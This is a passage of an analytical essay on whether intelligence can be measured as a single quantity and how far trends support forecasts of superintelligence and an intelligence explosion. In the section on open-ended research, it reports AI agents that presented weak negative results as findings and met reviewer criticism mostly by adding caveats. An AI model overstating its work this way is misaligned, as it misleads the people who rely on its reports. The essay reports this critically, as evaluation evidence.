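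Brock's test comes from the psychologist Joel Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*. An attribute such as length is a quantity, in Michell's sense, because its amounts consist of other amounts. Two metres consist of one metre and another metre. Nationality isn't a quantity, since no nationality consists of smaller ones. In full, the amounts have to meet five conditions:

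1. Any two amounts *a* and *b* are equal, or one of them equals the other plus a third amount.
2. *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*.
3. *a* + (*b* + *c*) = (*a* + *b*) + *c*.
4. Between any two different amounts there is another.
5. The series of amounts has no gaps.

The plus sign doesn't add numbers here. It means that one amount consists entirely of two others. In 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder proved that if an attribute has this structure, any amount *a* is some number *r* of times any other amount *b*:

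*a* = *r* × *b*

Measuring something means finding *r* for a chosen unit *b*, and this is what gives "twice as long" its meaning.

Only evidence can show whether an attribute is a quantity. Length can be tested directly by laying two rods end to end, finding a third that exactly spans them, and checking that it still does when the first two are swapped. Temperature is also a quantity, but the evidence for it is indirect, because combining two cups of water at 40 degrees doesn't produce water at 80 degrees. So intelligence could still be a quantity even though two mediocre chess players working together don't play as well as a grandmaster.

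Michell also describes a test for attributes that nobody can lay end to end, such as perceived brightness. Suppose lamps P, Q and R are in order of brightness, and so are lamps X, Y and Z. Someone judges the step from P to Q equal to the step from X to Y, and the step from Q to R equal to the step from Y to Z. If these steps are amounts, the person must also judge the step from P to R equal to the step from X to Z. People might judge them unequal, which would count against the hypothesis that perceived brightness is a quantity.

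A comparable test for intelligence would be much harder to run. In a review of a later book by Michell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi quotes a list of its requirements, including a way to identify people's general ability without using their test scores. Michell thought psychologists would need a much more developed theory of intelligence before they could do this.

Michell objects that psychologists made scales without first testing whether what they were scaling was a quantity. Most of them adopted a 1946 definition of measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. Under that definition, numbering the houses in a street counts as measuring them. Michell found 44 books in a university's psychology library that defined measurement, and none of the definitions resembled the one physicists use. This shows only that nobody has established that intelligence is a quantity. It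 could still be one, so Brock's title claims more than the argument supports.

IQ scores don't help settle whether intelligence is a quantity, because they are ranks that look like amounts. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that IQ was originally a person's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old therefore had an IQ of 120. Psychologists later abandoned mental age, which had never made sense for adults. They now compare each person with a reference group and fit the scores to a bell curve with an average of 100.

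The width of that curve is a convention. Legg and Hutter report that Americans commonly use a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, and Europeans 25. Two people who score 140 and 70 on the American scale would score about 167 and 50 on the European one. The first person would seem twice as intelligent as the second on the American scale, and more than three times as intelligent on the European.

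Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones can scratch which others. Topaz is at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. Mineralogists know this because they can also measure hardness in other ways. Nobody has another way to measure intelligence that would show how far apart the steps of the IQ scale are.

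A ranking of people also has a highest place, which among eight billion people corresponds to an IQ of about 195 on the American scale. A machine that narrowly beat everyone would get the same rank as one that beat everyone easily, so IQ can't measure how far a machine exceeds us.

### The general factor

Charles Spearman gave psychologists their best reason to treat intelligence as a single thing. In 1904 he reported that a child who was good at one sort of mental test was usually good at the rest. He proposed that two abilities lie behind a child's score on any test, a general one, which psychologists call *g*, and one specific to that test:

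score = (*a* × *g*) + *s*

Here *a* is how heavily the test depends on general ability, and *s* is the specific ability.

The pattern he noticed is one of the most reliable in psychology. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a defence of the general factor, gives the example of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson test, whose 29 parts all correlate positively with one another. The correlations range from 0.046 (almost no connection) to 0.728 (a strong one). General ability even predicts knowledge that few people have a practical reason to acquire. Krolo and Bates (2026), in *Bright People Know More About Wine*, tested 525 people and found that those one standard deviation higher in general ability scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on wine knowledge.

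The general intelligence factor is narrower than its name suggests. The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry points out in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever* that Ryle's varieties of intelligence included being careful, witty, observant and prudent, and that IQ tests do not measure most of them.

Spearman also didn't answer Michell's question. His experiments tested how many abilities lie behind the scores, and he assumed that each ability comes in amounts. A correlation also doesn't show that one thing in the head causes it. In *Beyond IQ*, Kevin McGrew (2026), lead author of the Woodcock-Johnson test, thinks that *g* may be better understood as an emergent property than as something in the brain.

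In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness. That factor wouldn't imply that a fit person could handle any physical task, such as surviving on Venus.

The most important question for forecasts about AI is whether the correlation holds outside our species, and Chollet gives a reason for caution. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it brilliantly must have a good general ability to learn, and will probably be good at other things. Deep Blue's engineers built it to play chess without that ability, so its skill at chess did not predict skill at anything else, and it had no other skills.

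Language models can do many more kinds of task than Deep Blue, but their skill at one is still a poor guide to their skill at another. Melanie Mitchell discusses this problem, commonly called jagged intelligence, in a Yale Review essay of that name. Researchers at Apple gave models simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant detail added. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. Every model in the study did substantially worse with such details. Those models are out of date, but the result shows why a machine's high score in advanced mathematics can't guarantee that it will do easy sums reliably, as a person's nearly would.

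Mitchell adds that people who design tests for humans assume that no test-taker has memorised large parts of the internet, so a score that predicts how well a person will do a job may not predict how well a machine will do it.

Machines may also have a general factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmarks into one scale. But spending more on a model tends to improve many of its skills at once, so a shared factor might reflect developers' budgets. The psychologist Steven Pinker raises a similar suspicion about *g* in an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences among people, but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. He compares it to a magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a powerful engine is likely to have a good sound system too, but that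 doesn't explain how engines work. He adds that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when simple programs could already beat people at several parts of those tests.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks as we do, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, showing superhuman insight and making absurd mistakes in the same subject. It follows that neither side should generalise from single tests. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle doesn't show that a machine lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it. Likewise, a machine's excellent IQ score is little evidence of what else it can do.

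### Two formal definitions

Computer scientists have tried to define intelligence in a way that would apply to any machine. Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions and condensed them into one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula for an agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

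The sum runs over every environment μ in the set E, and the terms mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, which could be a person, a rat or a program.
- **μ** is an environment. It responds to each of the agent's actions with something to observe and a reward, as a video game does.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward has a fixed limit.
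- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

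Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to build in Ockham's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but we would think it foolish to bet on 58. This weighting gives higher scores to agents that prefer the simpler guess.

Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it does well in one complicated environment and fails in nearly all the simple ones. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward does better. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every environment it might be in and every future that might follow. No computer could run AIXI. Nor can any computer calculate K exactly, so in practice one could only estimate an agent's score.

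By this measure, one agent is "twice as intelligent" as another if it can expect twice the weighted reward. But the length of a program depends on its programming language, and changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable agents, though they admit nobody has found an elegant way to remove the problem.

The scale also has a maximum, which is AIXI's score. Alexandr Wang's superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans would fit on the scale only if humans scored less than a thousandth of that maximum. That seems unlikely, since the simplest environments carry most of the weight and Legg and Hutter expect people to cope with those.

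Chollet objects to any definition that counts skill alone, because engineers can raise a program's skill by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying endless training data. For example, a program could store every situation it has met in a video game, along with a good move, and look up the nearest match. With enough data it would beat any player, but it could barely generalise. Chollet compares a program that engineers have written for one task to the paper on which someone has written a proof, because in both cases, he argues, the intelligence belongs to whoever worked out the solution.

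Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. To compare two systems, one has to choose a range of tasks and account for what each system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had met before. If one person learns good Spanish in 100 hours and another takes 1,000, the first seems better at learning languages, unless she already spoke Italian.

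The same system can score high on one of these definitions and low on the other. Suppose engineers build a program that stores the best way to act in each of the million simplest environments and can quickly identify which one it is in. Legg and Hutter's formula would give it a high score, because the formula adds up rewards regardless of how the system got its skill. Chollet's definition would give it a very low one, because the program has learned almost nothing for itself. Now suppose a robot can learn any household job from one demonstration but fails in simple artificial environments unlike anything in human life. It would score high on Chollet's definition, if the chosen tasks were human ones, and low on Legg and Hutter's.

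Real systems have shown part of this gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that a system can outdo educated adults at knowledge-heavy tasks yet score near zero on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Chollet designed to test his definition. In 2025 the best competition entry solved only 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI's second edition. Gemini 3 Deep Think has since done far better, but a percentage score measures skill, not efficiency. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

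Legg and Hutter reply that we don't normally judge intelligence by the resources behind it. If a rat could think as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their formula gives a higher score to an agent that learns quickly from little data, because the agent starts collecting rewards sooner, but the score doesn't depend on how much computation the agent uses.

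Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on how a machine acquired its skills. A machine that outperformed everyone at nearly everything would qualify even if its training had been extremely inefficient. Learning efficiency matters where nobody can supply the data in advance, as in a new branch of science or the first weeks of an epidemic. A machine limited to the skills it gained in training would do badly there, and people would still outperform it in domains they care about.

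### Exceeding people without a scale

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks it is a mistake to put all minds on one absolute scale. But he sees no reason why human efficiency should be the upper limit, and accepts that machines could have "intelligence beyond that of humans". These views are compatible, because one mind can exceed another without there being a single scale that ranks all minds.

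Suppose that a person and two machines take tests on three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine A | 95 | 90 | 20 |
| Machine B | 95 | 90 | 75 |

Whether machine A is better than the human depends on how much each task matters. With equal weights, A wins by 68 to 60. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, A's total is

(0.2 × 95) + (0.2 × 90) + (0.6 × 20) = 49

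and the human wins by 60 to 49. If the first two tasks count equally, the result flips when the third carries about 45% of the weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel have this sort of case in mind when they say that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary. One model of intelligence might give a system 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give it something quite different.

Machine B beats the human on every task. If the weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, its lead is

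35*w*₁ + 30*w*₂ + 15*w*₃

which is above zero for any positive weights. We don't even need the marks to be amounts. If an examiner replaced every mark with its square or its logarithm, B would still come first on each task. A ranking of the Mohs kind is enough, so Michell's objection doesn't touch the claim that B exceeds the human. It does rule out the claim that B is twice as intelligent, or 25% more intelligent, since those need a unit.

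Bostrom's definition requires a machine to exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest", which is close to B's position but not identical to it. If a machine won at 99 tasks out of 100, someone who cared almost only about the last could still prefer the human. The definition also needs a list of domains, and people can argue about what belongs on it. Counting arithmetic as fifty domains, for example, would increase the share of domains in which a calculator exceeds people, but a list is still a much weaker requirement than a scale.

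To say that a machine "greatly" exceeds humans, we need a little more than rankings, but we don't need a unit of intelligence. In chess we could say that a program greatly exceeds the world champion if it beats the champion as reliably as the champion beats a club player. In surgery or law we would use other comparisons, and we would never have to convert one field's comparison into another's.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do, so animals don't stand on a ladder with us at the top. This shows that two minds have no overall order when each is better at some things. But Kelly overlooks the case where a machine is better than a human on every dimension, and there the two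 can be ranked.

Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", which would rule out any real machine like B. His reason is the engineering rule that nobody can optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose device always loses to specialised ones. Even if this is true, a superintelligence would have to beat people, not the best specialised machines. A decathlete loses to champion sprinters and javelin throwers but still beats nearly everyone else at both events. An agent can also call on specialised programs, so it could win at chess by using a chess engine even if it played badly itself.

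Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise doubt that AI will exceed us at everything. They think that as long as machines work differently from us, we will probably keep some strengths that machines lack. This is a reasonable guess about what developers will achieve, and anyone can check it by looking for tasks that people still do better. Kelly (2026) suggests in *Without a theory of intelligence* that researchers will use AI to separate intelligence into its components and examine them. If they succeed, they might find the independent evidence about abilities that Michell said psychologists lacked.

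Pinker makes a different objection to superintelligence. He compares it to Superman's "superpower", which combines flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength. Anyone can define the word and would recognize Superman, but no single physiology produces all those abilities, and no amount of steroids would give them to anyone. We do build machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, but they use different technologies.

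Aaronson replies that if we could recognise a superintelligence, the idea is coherent, and the only question is whether one could exist. He suggests a machine as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. He also imagines a 19th-century sceptic hearing about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a diary and doing hard sums. The sceptic might well have asked why one machine should do such different things, but computers now do all of them.

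Aaronson's argument about coherence is stronger than Pinker's, but Pinker's point still weakens some forecasts. Forecasters who extrapolate a single quantity called intelligence assume that machines will acquire all its component abilities together. If intelligence is a bundle of abilities, forecasters have to give reasons to expect machines to master each one, or identify a common method, such as training on tasks that a computer can mark, and show how many of the abilities it can teach.

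Some of those most worried about superintelligence accept that intelligence is not a single quantity. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an If Anyone Builds It supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers "No". Yudkowsky and Soares grant that more computing hardware may not always produce a smarter AI, and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they reply that people far outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between machines and people.

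That reply is sound, and it applies the argument about machine B to species. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* similarly calls the objection a quibble, like denying that a machine could be larger than a human because "largeness" is ill-defined. A lorry is larger than a person by height, weight and volume, so we can call it larger without choosing one of those measures. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) argues that intelligence need only exist in the ordinary fuzzy way that other concepts do.

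Conceding that intelligence isn't a scalar does, however, weaken one argument that AI could surpass us suddenly. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) drew intelligence as a line, with a "village idiot" and Einstein very close together and a chimpanzee far behind them. AGI Friday uses the same picture to suggest that AI could leap from below the human range to far above it before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky supported the picture by arguing that all human brains have the same parts and differ only in minor ways. But similar brain designs needn't mean similar abilities, and if intelligence isn't a scalar, we can't use a distance on the line to estimate how long a machine would take to cross it. Forecasters don't need the line to say that machines may come to outclass us, but to say how soon, they need measurements of particular capabilities over time.

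## Whether past progress supports a forecast

Forecasters who have measurements of capability usually extrapolate from them. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that AI researchers were extrapolating from too little progress. He called this the first-step fallacy, the mistake of taking an early success as proof that the same path leads to the final goal. Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term, and in 2012 he compared the mistake to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by climbing further. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared claims of progress in AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

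The objection is to inferring future progress from past progress, so it applies even if machines have some intelligence. A chess program may be intelligent in its way, but its methods may not lead to any other kind of intelligence. Dreyfus added that anyone who calls something a first step assumes that there is a last one.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes this mistake as believing that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She quotes people who hailed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much broader. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) makes her point cautiously, stating that advances in narrow AI may not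 apply to general AI.

The fallacy shows only that an early success may not be a step towards the goal, so it could still be one. GPT-3 has a better claim to have been a step than Deep Blue had. Its developers made more capable models by enlarging the same kind of network and training it further, whereas nobody made a language model by improving Deep Blue.

### Dreyfus's own forecasts

Dreyfus also made forecasts. In a 1965 paper he compared AI research to alchemy and argued that the field's early successes were running out. The mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), in which he found three claims in Dreyfus's work: that there is a limit to what computers can do, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay only a little beyond what programs could already do.

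Papert thought that a limit "somewhere" had no bearing on research unless Dreyfus could say where it was. Some limits apply to people as well as computers, since neither can draw a round square. Papert also asked how Dreyfus was measuring progress when he claimed that it had stagnated. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on specialised problems, and an outsider could mistake that change for stagnation.

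Papert's complaint about the nearby limit has held up best. He accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as evidence that no algorithm would work, and of judging all computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade. He asked whether a computer with a million times the capacity might do better. Dreyfus had written about chess programs as if the latest news were a child's victory over one in 1960, but a machine beat Dreyfus himself while his paper was in press.

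Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) were kinder to Dreyfus, calling his 1965 claims "astoundingly prescient" in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, often for the right reasons. He saw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, that meaning depends on context, and that people recognise objects by unconscious processes.

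Dreyfus mistakenly treated these difficulties as a limit on what AI could achieve. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", and did not foresee that researchers would develop new methods. By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of ambiguity. Dreyfus was largely right about the methods he had examined, but he had no good grounds for judging methods nobody had tried.

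### When a trend supports a forecast

A monkey's height up a tree is a perfectly good measure of its progress towards the moon. The forecast fails because climbing stops working at the treetop. An extrapolation is reasonable to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. The measure tracks the target, so a higher score means being closer to the thing forecast.
2. Whatever produced the past gains will go on working at least as well.
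3. No known barrier lies in between.

A ten-year-old who is 138 centimetres tall and growing six centimetres a year would be 2.58 metres tall at thirty if she kept growing at that rate. The measurements are accurate, but everyone knows the forecast is wrong because people stop growing. Nobody has seen an earlier case of AI development run its full course, so there may be a limit that nobody knows about. That is a reason to trust an extrapolation less the further it goes beyond the record.

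Armstrong and colleagues also suggest checking whether a trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the power of computer chips, passes fairly well because it averages the work of so many engineers that no single missing idea would have stopped it. Armstrong and colleagues call such work grind and contrast it with insight, which needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved in 2014. A proof was found with AI in November 2026, but that doesn't mean anyone could have worked out the date in 2014.

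Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI models to schoolchildren does badly on the first condition. In 2024 he expected AI to make another jump by 2027 as large as the one from preschooler (GPT-2) to high schooler (GPT-4), which had taken four years. School grades indicate what children can do because children learn things in roughly the same order, which machines don't follow. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers could more easily play checkers like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old. Calling a model a "high schooler" is therefore a poor guide to what it will be able to do next.

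Aschenbrenner did better on the second condition. He expected developers to keep adding computing power and finding more efficient methods, and they have. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The forecast may turn out nearly right. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He says the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. If another jump does arrive by 2027, that will count in favor of the argument about computing power, since the school grades only made the forecast more vivid.

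### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI has a more careful measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale. By Epoch AI's count, it includes 41 of them. The index combines benchmarks because a single one usually stops being useful within one to three years, when the best models get nearly everything right.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The formula is

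expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145, but different slopes:

| Capability of the model | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The program also gives a range of plausible values for each model, because benchmark results are noisy.

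Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those numbers are arbitrary, so ratios between scores are meaningless, as with IQ, but the formula can convert a difference in points into a change in benchmark scores. A gain of 14 points would take a model from 20% to about 83% on ARC-AGI, but only from 20% to about 43% on WeirdML.

The best models have gained roughly 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason before answering. Models without such training improved by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024. At 14 points a year from there, scores would have reached about 167 by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

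*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, recommends it for simple forecasts and proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations. One has already occurred. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated the pace of progress at about eight points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. A forecast made in early 2024 by extending the existing trend would therefore have been too low.

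This complicates the argument for forecasters on both sides. The training method changed for the better, which the second condition allows. But the trend depends more on the timing of particular discoveries than Moore's law does. If developers had discovered reasoning training two years later, progress would probably have sped up two years later. Progress could slow if that kind of training stops producing gains and nobody finds a replacement. The index has about two years of data at the current pace, which makes it a fair guide to next year but a poor one to 2035.

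The first condition causes more trouble. Epoch AI fits the index only to the scores of AI models, so no point on the scale marks the level of a human expert, let alone a superintelligence, and a rising line doesn't show when AI will reach either. A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on an index made only from mathematics benchmarks and 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

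High scores on benchmarks also don't guarantee good work. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks from their organisation's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. They concluded that AI could not yet do the staff's jobs. The next month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models on real tasks, including the two at the top of the index. None met the standard expected of an employee.

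Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between AI models' estimated abilities and their performance in use at AI companies. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Some forecasters estimate time horizons from index scores. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, their estimates are 33 times what OpenAI sees when its own staff use the models and 41 times what Google sees. An estimate of 40 hours, for example, would correspond to about 73 minutes in OpenAI's experience.

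The comparison is imperfect because staff choose which tasks to hand over, and real tasks come with unclear instructions and missing files. But a forecast that machines will do people's work has to allow for those things too.

### Tasks that are hard to mark

Many benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, and developers train models on similar tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. If they are right about the chasm, the index mostly measures performance on the verifiable tasks.

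In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two AI papers that weren't yet public, so that no model could look up the findings. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

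The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored two out of six and one out of six, both clear rejections. They had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers read their drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, it failed in similar ways.

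Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Still, the faults were not subtle, and METR has found something similar. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

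These results measure the gap only once, so they can't show how fast AI is improving. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. A train that leaves two hours after another and travels at the same speed is always behind, but it still arrives. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that it will catch up because skills carry over and because checking is a matter of degree. For example, a novelist's judgment takes longer to test than a line of code, but readers eventually give a verdict.

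The critics' own experiments provide some evidence for Todd's view. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), from the same research project as the two rejected papers, describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. A person had to step in only once, after the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials. The job was long and messy, but it had a clear end point, unlike a research question.

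Todd's survey of rapid progress omits tasks that nobody knows how to score, a gap that is hard to avoid because showing improvement at a task requires scoring it. Todd also concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Naam has some evidence that the length of task that models could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, though four months is too short to settle the matter.

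Repeating the experiment could settle the question, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to run such tests regularly with newer models. If the index rises another 20 points while researchers keep rejecting the agents' papers just as firmly, the gap between the index and the agents' research ability is growing. But if researchers start accepting the papers, the delayed progress Todd described is arriving.

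### The record of optimists and sceptics

Optimists have often been wrong about dates, and Mitchell collects examples. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year.

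Sceptics have often been wrong about limits. Besides his remarks on chess, Dreyfus argued in 1967 that a computer-controlled arm couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Papert mocked this claim as metaphysics intruding on engineering, and robots have since played the game against people. In 2025 critics could still cite the second edition of the ARC-AGI puzzles as evidence of AI's limits, but by February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think could solve most of them.

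A claim that machines can't do something is refuted for good once a machine does it, whereas Simon's missed deadline didn't show that the machines he predicted would never come. This doesn't make optimists better forecasters, since someone who keeps predicting success "soon" can be wrong for sixty years and right once. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed among themselves about as widely as laypeople did, and over a third of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years after they were made.

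Extrapolating a measured trend has a somewhat better record. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009, mostly by projecting exponential trends in computing. Volunteers checked 172 of these statements for Armstrong and colleagues and rated about 42% as true or weakly true. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct. The researchers considered the 42% impressive for such specific claims, but advised paying more attention to Kurzweil's model than to his judgment.

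The chasm is a safer claim than Dreyfus's boundary, because Kapoor and colleagues say only that agents can't do open-ended research *yet*, and their test could show when that is no longer true. Other proposed limits should be stated as carefully. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that models playing a complex board game struggled to learn from experience, which is one of the abilities Ryle looked for in an intelligent person. That may be a real barrier. But according to Mantell and Stewart, the best models took six months to go from struggling to win at all in another strategy game, *Slay the Spire*, to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

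## Whether gains in capability compound

A trend line extends the pace of past research into the future. If AI systems take over part of the research, each improvement could help produce the next, and progress would be faster than the trend. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this in 1965.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

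That was too confident. A machine that surpasses any one person might still do worse than the thousands of people who work together at an AI company. The machines it designs could also be only slightly better than it is. If each improvement is half as big as the last, the improvements soon become negligible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" for this reason in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointing out that ideas may become harder to find, or that progress may have to wait for something AI can't speed up.

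### Chalmers's version

Good's argument starts from machine intelligence, so anyone who thinks that machine intelligence is a category mistake can reject it at once. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that it no longer depends on the word. It runs roughly as follows:

1. There is some capacity, G, such that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at building systems with G.
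2. People can build systems that have more G than people do.
3. G is correlated with some ability, H, that we care about, so that large enough gains in G bring gains in H.
4. So, unless something intervenes, G will explode and H will explode with it.

The things that might intervene include a disaster, a shortage of resources, and a decision to stop.

G could be the ability to find training methods that need less computing power, and H could be the ability to do medical research. Chalmers calls G a cognitive capacity, but the argument doesn't require G to be cognitive. Engineers can try a new training method and see whether it saves computing power. Someone who thinks the machine only imitates research can accept the whole argument, as long as the imitation produces methods that work.

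This directly answers the category-error objection, because it doesn't use the premise that the objection attacks. It also fills a gap in the surpassing argument, which left open whether the steps upward would shrink toward zero. They won't if gains in G are at least proportionate.

A critic therefore has to deny one of Chalmers's premises, and each denial is a claim about capability. A critic who denies premise 2 claims that AI will never be better than people at building AI, and one who denies premise 3 claims that a machine could become superb at AI research without getting better at much else. Most sceptics deny premise 1. They accept that AI can help improve AI but expect each gain to lead to a smaller one.

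### Bostrom's formula

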